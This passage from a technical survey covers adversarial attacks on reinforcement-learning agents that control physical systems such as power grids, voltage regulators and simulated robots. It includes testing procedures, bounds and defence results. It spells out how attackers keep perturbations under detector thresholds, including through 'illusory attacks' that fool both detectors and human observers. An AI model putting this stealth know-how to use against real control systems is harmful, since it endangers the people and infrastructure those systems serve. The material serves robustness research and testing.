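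Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Optimal Attack Strategies Subject to Detection Constraints Against Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who wants to move a linear system to a target state despite such a detector. Their earlier attacker paid for detectability through an extra term in its cost. This one faces a hard constraint. If b is the amount by which the attack shifts z, then at every step

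bᵀ Σ⁻¹ b ≤ δ

For δ below τ, the chance of an alarm at any step is then at most the chance that D would exceed (√τ − √δ)² without an attack. For example, with one sensor and τ = 9, an alarm requires an error of three standard deviations, and false alarms occur at 0.27% of steps. If δ = 0.25, the attacker may shift the error by half a standard deviation, and the chance of an alarm is at most 1.2%.

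The limit applies to single steps, but alarms add up over time. Over 1,000 steps, the operator would normally see about 3 alarms, while the attack could cause up to 12. Someone who counts alarms might notice the difference even though the attacker never broke the constraint.

The attacker must also plan how to stop. Once it has moved the system away from the state the sensors report, a sudden return to true readings would produce a large error. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only attacks that leave some way to satisfy the constraint at every later step. For δ = 0, they show that the best attack is a linear function of the attacker's state estimate and triggers alarms only at the false-alarm rate. An adversary that alters only observations could do nothing in this case, because its first false reading would shift z, but Chen and colleagues' attacker may also be able to alter actuators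 and cancel the visible effects. For positive δ, they give an exact algorithm and a faster one that may miss the best attack.

**Matching the pattern instead of each reading.** An observation adversary can still be undetectable if the system is random enough. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, compare what the agent could plausibly have seen with and without an attack. Let p be the probability of a whole sequence of observations and actions in normal operation, and p_χ its probability under attack. The adversary minimises the agent's return subject to

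KL(p ‖ p_χ) = E[ log( p / p_χ ) ] ≤ β

where the average is over normal operation and β is the chosen limit. When this divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test based on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

Their small example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions, and then the episode ends. Without an attack, its expected return is 1. An ordinary adversary always shows the wrong state and reduces the return to 0. However, the agent then sees the rarer state in two thirds of episodes instead of one third. No one could detect this from a single episode, but it would be hard to miss after 100.

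In the undetectable attack, the adversary always reports the wrong state when the true state is the rarer one, but only half the time when it is the more common one. The agent then sees each state exactly as often as usual, and its expected return is 1/6. To stay undetectable, the adversary therefore gives up a sixth of the possible damage.

This attack has to be random, because any deterministic rule that ever reports a false state changes how often each state appears. In longer tasks, it also has to account for everything the agent has seen and done. Franzmeyer and colleagues note that the KL constraint can't be written as a sum of costs over individual steps. A tester therefore can't add it to g(s, a) and run ordinary value iteration.

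In control tasks such as the cart-pole, they build a perfect illusion by choosing a false starting state and simulating how it would respond to the agent's actions. The agent balances an imaginary pole that obeys the usual physics, while its pushes act on a real pole in a different position. The false readings may be far from the true ones, which would make b large in Chen and colleagues' terms, but the detector would still measure normal errors. Keeping b small is therefore sufficient to limit alarms, but not necessary.

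For less strict limits, Franzmeyer and colleagues train the adversary to minimise the agent's return plus a weighted KL divergence. They find a suitable weight during training by raising it when the divergence exceeds β and lowering it otherwise. Their printed update subtracts the divergence, which would reward detectable attacks, so the sign should be positive.

The researchers tested the attacks on CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using a detector trained on normal runs and set to a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detector caught almost all ordinary attacks but very few illusory ones. Ordinary attacks did more damage before any adjustment for detection, but illusory attacks did more when the researchers counted the damage as zero in every episode that the detector flagged.

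That adjustment favours stealth, since a detected attack may already have made the pole fall before the alarm. The researchers also tuned β to the detector's sensitivity in each task, an advantage that the ordinary attacks didn't have. An adversary facing an unknown detector might do worse.

They also showed videos of CartPole and Pendulum to ten people who had first watched the normal system. The participants recognised ordinary attacks with high accuracy, but they were almost as likely to judge a run normal when it was under an illusory attack as when it was not attacked. With only ten participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that people can't tell the two apart.

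### Whether a small ε means an unnoticed attack

Testers often justify a small ε by saying that nobody would notice the perturbation. This argument comes from image classification, where a person looking at one picture can't see a tiny change in each pixel. It is weaker for an agent that receives a long sequence of measurements from a physical system.

Whether an error stands out depends on the sensor's normal noise. An error of 0.05 is invisible in a single reading if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.005, the same error is ten times the normal noise. Even with the noisier sensor, a constant error becomes detectable over time. The average of 900 independent readings has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so an error of 0.05 puts the average three standard deviations from a trusted reference, such as a second sensor.

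Small perturbations to an agent's readings can also break physical rules. In many benchmark tasks, the current state and action exactly determine the next state, and the readings contain no noise. A detector that knows the dynamics can then catch a perturbation of almost any size, unless the false readings form a sequence that the dynamics allow. This may partly explain why the detector in the illusory-attack experiments caught ordinary attacks so reliably.

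A large ε, on the other hand, doesn't make an attack obvious. The imaginary pole can differ from the real one by more than any commonly used budget and still look normal to anyone who sees only the agent's readings, but a camera pointed at the real pole would reveal the attack. Detectability therefore depends on which signals the adversary controls and what else the operator can check, neither of which ε measures.

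The budget is still useful for describing an adversary with limited access to a sensor, or the largest error that faulty hardware might produce. A tester who claims that an attack would go unnoticed needs to name the detector and report its false-alarm rate, how long it watches, and the damage done before the first alarm. The damage matters because an attacker who can crash the system in ten steps may not need to stay hidden after that.

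## Checking a test and carrying its result to other goals

When an agent keeps most of its reward under attack, the agent may be robust or the attack may be weak, and a tester needs further runs to tell which. Even a strong attack shows only how the agent performs against one adversary goal. On simple systems, a calculation can show how badly the agent would perform against another.

### A procedure for running or judging a test

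A tester can follow these steps, and a reader can use them to check a published test:

1. Name the harm in physical terms, with a threshold, such as "the room stays above 27 °C for more than an hour".
2. Write g as a function of the true state and the agent's action. Check on a small example that the best attack under g causes the harm.
3. Log the harm separately from g, and log it without an attack too.
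4. Run random and constant errors with the same budget for comparison.
5. Repeat the test with several agents, several adversaries per agent and several values of ε.
6. Score every adversary on the measure for every goal, not just its own.

The third step guards against a reward scale that hides the damage. In Chung and Zhang's voltage test, the attack that cut the reward more caused fewer voltage violations. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, attacked agents that run a simulated power grid and logged both the reward and the number of steps before a blackout. One of the attacks lowered the weakest agent's score only from −80.5 to −91.2, on a scale from −100 to 100, but cut the time to a blackout from 128 steps to 27.

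Random errors alone are a weak comparison, because many systems average them out. Adding constant errors takes only 2n runs for a system with n state components, two for each component, with its error held at +ε in one run and −ε in the other.

For the fifth step, the spread that papers print after a result is often too narrow. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues give 2511 ± 1117 for one agent on the Ant robot over 50 episodes. This makes the average uncertain by about 160 points, but only for that agent and that adversary. Sun and colleagues measured −1296 for an agent of the same type under the PA-AD attack. When Li and colleagues trained this type of agent again in 2025, it kept 2355 points under the same attack and budget. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. This protects readers from a lucky result, but it doesn't show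 how fragile the less robust agents were.

Testing with a single strong attack isn't enough either. On Walker2d, Li and colleagues' agent of this type scored 3356 points under the learned adversary of 2021 but only 997 under PA-AD. An agent trained by another robust method did worse under the 2021 adversary, scoring 426 points compared with 1353 under PA-AD.

The sixth step takes little extra work, since the runs already exist. For any kind of harm, the amount one attack causes is a lower bound on what the best attack could cause. If an adversary trained to reduce reward also makes the system oscillate badly, the tester has found a weakness to oscillation. If the system doesn't oscillate, the tester has learned little, because the adversary wasn't trained to cause oscillation.

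### Telling a robust agent from a failed attack

Several patterns in the logs point to a faulty test:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| g rises but the harm does not | g rewards something else | Watch some runs and rewrite g |
| Neither rises at any budget | The target is out of reach, or the search failed | Work backwards from the target, or try a much larger ε |
| A trained attack does worse on g than random or constant errors | The search failed | Start the search from the better attack |
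| g falls as ε grows | The search failed at the larger ε | Reuse the attack from the smaller ε |
| An attack trained on another agent does better on g | The search failed on this agent | Continue training from the transferred attack |

Pan and colleagues' results contain an example of the last pattern. Their adversary disconnects power lines instead of falsifying observations, at most once every 50 steps, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. They trained one adversary against each of three agents and then ran every adversary on every agent. The table gives the agents' scores:

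| Adversary trained against | Competition winner | Third-placed agent | Baseline agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47.9 | 2.7 | −80.5 |
| Competition winner | −81.7 | −64.9 | −91.2 |
| Third-placed agent | −49.2 | −50.6 | −92.2 |
| Baseline agent | −23.1 | −6.8 | −94.1 |

The adversary trained against the winner did more damage to the third-placed agent than the adversary trained against that agent itself, so the latter wasn't the best possible adversary. A tester using only the adversary trained on the baseline agent would have seen the third-placed agent lose less than 10 points and might have called it robust. Pan and colleagues conclude that stronger agents make better training opponents for an adversary. All three adversaries had the same goal, so the table shows only how attacks transfer between agents and doesn't cover transfer between goals.

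In a small system, the tester can work backwards from the target states to check whether a search failed because the target is unreachable. In a large system, the tester can raise the attack budget ε far beyond the value of interest. If the attack then succeeds, the code and the reward work, and the tester can lower ε in steps, starting each search from the previous attack. The smallest budget that still works is an upper limit on the budget an adversary needs. The tester can also run the same search against an agent with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure against a new agent is only weak evidence that the new agent is robust.

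### One loop under several goals

A system with one state variable is enough to show how far the best attacks for different goals can diverge. The agent's action u changes the state x directly, and the agent tries to correct half of the deviation it observes:

x′ = x + u, with u = −0.5(x + δ) and |δ| ≤ ε

If the adversary holds δ constant, x settles at −δ. The agent then observes 0 and does nothing, so the effort is zero. If the adversary switches the sign of δ at every step, x settles into a swing with x = δ/3, and u = −2δ/3. A third attack picks the sign at random at each step. The table gives long-run averages:

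| Error δ | Deviation, x² | Effort, u² | x² + 2u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε² | 0 | ε² |
| Alternating sign | ε²/9 | 4ε²/9 | ε² |
| Random sign | ε²/3 | ε²/3 | ε² |

The constant error is the best attack on deviation, and the alternating error is the best attack on effort. The proof treats δ as a mixture of waves. A wave with frequency ω, in radians per step, is constant at ω = 0 and alternates at ω = π. Since x′ = 0.5x − 0.5δ, a wave e^(iωt) in δ produces the same wave in x, multiplied by −0.5/(e^(iω) − 0.5). Squaring the size of this factor gives the gain for deviation:

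1 / (5 − 4 cos ω)

The action is u = x′ − x, which multiplies the gain by |e^(iω) − 1|² = 2 − 2 cos ω. The gain for effort is therefore

(2 − 2 cos ω) / (5 − 4 cos ω)

The gain for deviation peaks at 1 when ω = 0, and the gain for effort peaks at 4/9 when ω = π.

These peaks limit every attack, not just pure waves. By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squares of a sequence equals the total of the squared strengths of its waves. For a run that starts at 0, the sum of x² therefore can't exceed the peak gain times the sum of δ², where each δ² is at most ε². The limit also holds for a run that stops after a finite number of steps, because letting the loop continue without errors can't reduce the sum of x². The same argument applies to u² and to an adversary that reacts to the state, because its choices still form a sequence of errors within the budget.

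Errors with random signs do better on each goal than the best attack for the other goal. They cause three times as much squared deviation as the alternating error, which is the best attack for effort. They also cause some control effort, while the constant error, which is the best attack for deviation, causes none. A tester interested in effort would therefore learn more from random errors than from the attack that maximizes deviation.

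**Combined costs.** For the quadratic cost x² + ρu², the gain is

(1 + ρ(2 − 2 cos ω)) / (5 − 4 cos ω)

This is a ratio of two linear functions of cos ω, so it either rises or falls throughout the range from ω = 0 to ω = π, and its peak is at one end. The constant error scores ε² and the alternating error scores (1 + 4ρ)ε²/9, which are equal at ρ = 2. Below that weight, the adversary should hold the system at an offset. Above it, the adversary should make the agent push back and forth at every step. The two errors have very different effects on the system even when their scores are close. At ρ = 2.1, for example, the alternating error scores only about 4% more than the constant one.

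At exactly ρ = 2, the gain is 1 at every frequency. A short calculation confirms this:

x² + 2u² = δ² + 2(x² − x′²)

The last term cancels from one step to the next, so any attack that always uses the full budget scores ε² on average. No attack can beat noise here, so a trained attack that only matches it has not failed. The equation also shows that, for a given average of δ², an adversary that causes more deviation must cause less control effort.

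Control effort and step-to-step movement are the same quantity in this loop because u = x′ − x, so every result for one holds for the other. The two quantities differ for the lightly damped mass, which barely moved under rapid switching.

The best attack also depends on how effort is measured. To cause the largest single push, the adversary holds δ at −ε until x approaches ε, then switches to +ε. The agent then pushes with a force close to ε, compared with 2ε/3 under the alternating error. Li, Topcu and Chinchali's battery attacks also differed by whether effort meant the highest action or the total.

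### A bound that holds for every goal

Russo and Proutiere prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose to an attack, based on how much a perturbation can change the agent's action probabilities. Let α be the largest change that any perturbation within ε causes in any state, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of |π(a | s) − π(a | s̄)| over all actions, where s̄ is the perturbed version of state s. An α of 0 means no such perturbation changes the agent's behaviour, and an α of 1 means that in some state an attack can make the agent take only actions it would otherwise never take.

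The argument works for any adversary reward g with |g| ≤ G. Let V be the discounted sum of g without an attack, V̄ the same sum under attack, and Q and Q̄ the corresponding Q-values. In state s, with observation s̄, the difference splits into two parts:

V(s) − V̄(s) = Σₐ [π(a | s) − π(a | s̄)] Q(s, a) + Σₐ π(a | s̄) [Q(s, a) − Q̄(s, a)]

The first part is the effect of acting differently now. Q is never larger than G/(1−γ) in size, so this part is at most 2αG/(1−γ). The second part is the effect of continuing under attack from the next state. If D is the largest difference between V and V̄ in any state, this part is at most γD. Together they give D ≤ 2αG/(1−γ) + γD, and therefore

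D ≤ 2αG / (1−γ)²

Russo and Proutiere's bound for lost reward is 2α(R + γ max|V^π|)/(1−γ), where R bounds the reward. It is smaller than the general bound if the agent's normal value is small, and otherwise agrees with it. The general bound is one of the few results that carry over from one goal to all the others, because its proof does not require g to be the negated reward. It also covers target states, control effort within an actuator limit, and goals that add a memory to the adversary's state.

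But the bound is very loose. V and V̄ each lie between −G/(1−γ) and G/(1−γ), so they can't differ by more than 2G/(1−γ) under any attack. The bound is tighter than that limit only if α is below 1 − γ, or 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99. Many agents with continuous actions sample them from a normal distribution. For such an agent, α stays below 0.01 only if no perturbation moves the mean by more than about 2.5% of the standard deviation.

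For a deterministic policy, α is 1 whenever a perturbation changes the action, however slightly. At γ = 0.99, this makes the bound 100 times larger than the trivial limit. Russo and Proutiere suggest that smoothness explains why their continuous-control agents were harder to attack than their discrete-action agents. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't support it because the continuous-control agents were deterministic. The two kinds of agents also mostly performed different tasks.

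A different argument gives a tighter limit. While the attacked and unattacked systems are in the same state, one can pair their actions so that they differ with probability at most α. The two runs still agree after step t with probability at least (1−α)^(t+1). Adding up the possible differences gives

D ≤ 2αG / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γα)]

This never exceeds the trivial limit. At γ = 0.99, it is about half of that limit for α = 0.01 and about 9% of it for α = 0.001. Useful guarantees for long tasks therefore still require either an agent that hardly reacts to any perturbation within the budget or an analysis of the particular system, as in the one-variable loop.

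### Defences and the goals they faced

An agent under attack no longer sees the true state, but remembering earlier observations can help it work out what that state is. Russo and Proutiere found that agents with a recurrent network were harder to attack on MountainCar and CartPole, though they tested only one recurrent agent per task, compared with three ordinary ones. Their attack policy also chose each perturbation from the current state alone, without access to the agent's memory, so it may not have been the strongest attack on a recurrent agent.

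In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed a policy with eight memory states for the small grid on which the best attack had trapped the agent. It almost eliminated the effect of that attack. On simulated robots, memory by itself helped much less, as the second row of this table shows. Each cell gives the agent's mean return without an attack, then its lowest mean return under six types of attack:

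| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| Against a Q-value gradient attack | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| Alternating | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
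| Alternating, with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| Alternating, with memory and penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

In alternating training, the adversary learns to attack the current agent, then the agent learns to cope with the current adversary, and the two steps repeat. Combined with memory and a penalty on sharp changes in behaviour, this method gave the best result under attack on all four robots. Training against the weaker gradient attack left Hopper and Walker2d worse off than no defence. All six attacks were designed to lower the agent's return, and they didn't include PA-AD, which appeared later.

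Training against the strongest adversary can also make the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues trained an Ant agent this way, and it lost only 4% of its return under the worst of six attacks. But it earned 1709 without an attack, less than a third of what an ordinary agent earned, so relative loss alone would overstate how good the agent is. Li and colleagues explain that a strong adversary lowers the training score of fragile policies so much that learning gets stuck before it can pass through them to better ones. In a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution.

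Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, trains the agent against an adversary that changes its action probabilities as much as possible, whether or not this lowers its reward. It also includes some training without attacks. With BARPO, the Ant agent earned a return of 5024 without an attack and 2825 under the worst attack. On Hopper, the worst-case return was only 4% above that of the next-best method. Since BARPO's adversary doesn't use the reward to choose its perturbations, the agent might also resist attacks with other goals, but Li and colleagues measured only its return.

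**Power-grid agents.** Pan and colleagues continued training the competition winner against a fixed adversary. Each cell of the table gives the mean reward and the number of steps before a blackout, out of at most 864:

| Trained against | No attack | Random disconnections | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.2 / 738 | −72.1 / 65 | −76.5 / 46 |
| Random disconnections | 42.2 / 746 | −60.2 / 102 | −85.7 / 24 |
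| Learned adversary | 56.3 / 864 | −24.1 / 308 | −39.0 / 333 |

Training against the learned adversary also protected the agent from random disconnections and improved its normal operation. But training against random disconnections made the agent perform slightly worse against the learned adversary. Pan and colleagues don't report training a new adversary against the improved agent, so a new search might find weaknesses that the old adversary never used.

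**Voltage control.** Chung and Zhang trained one agent against a single-step gradient attack (FGSM) and another against a multi-step one (PGD). They began the attacks after 1,000 of 9,000 training episodes, so that the agent could first learn the task. They then tested both agents against both attacks:

| Trained against | Tested against | Reward | Voltage violations | Device switches per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
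| FGSM | FGSM | −9.43 | 0 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | PGD | −10.35 | 257 | 7.18 |
| PGD | FGSM | −9.16 | 0 | 8.69 |
| PGD | PGD | −8.49 | 0 | 6.24 |

The agent trained against PGD avoided violations under both PGD and FGSM, while an agent without this training had thousands under either attack. However, the trained agent switched devices 39% more often under FGSM than under PGD. Switching is close to control effort because it wears out equipment. Chung and Zhang give no switching figures for the undefended agent, so readers can't tell whether the defence increases wear. Both attacks plan only one action ahead, and neither tries to cause switching.

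None of these five studies trained an agent against one adversary goal and then attacked it with an adversary pursuing another. They varied the attack method, the attacked agent or the measure, but the adversary always aimed to lower the agent's own reward. The voltage study comes closest because it counts violations and switches separately, but the agent's reward already penalises both.

Some defences don't depend on the adversary's goal. Schott and colleagues describe safety shields, which block actions that would break a rule and substitute safe ones. A shield can prevent only harms that experts have defined in advance. But if it reads the same false observations as the agent, the adversary may deceive both.

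The one-variable loop shows why a tester can't assume that a defence carries over. Let the agent correct a fraction k of the observed deviation instead of half, so that u = −k(x + δ), with k no greater than 1. The worst long-run averages are then

deviation: ε², effort: (2k / (2 − k))² ε²

Lowering k from 0.5 to 0.1 makes the agent respond much more gently and cuts the worst-case effort by a factor of 40, from 0.44ε² to 0.011ε². The worst-case deviation doesn't change, because a constant error still moves x by the full ε. The agent also takes seven steps to halve a real deviation, instead of one.
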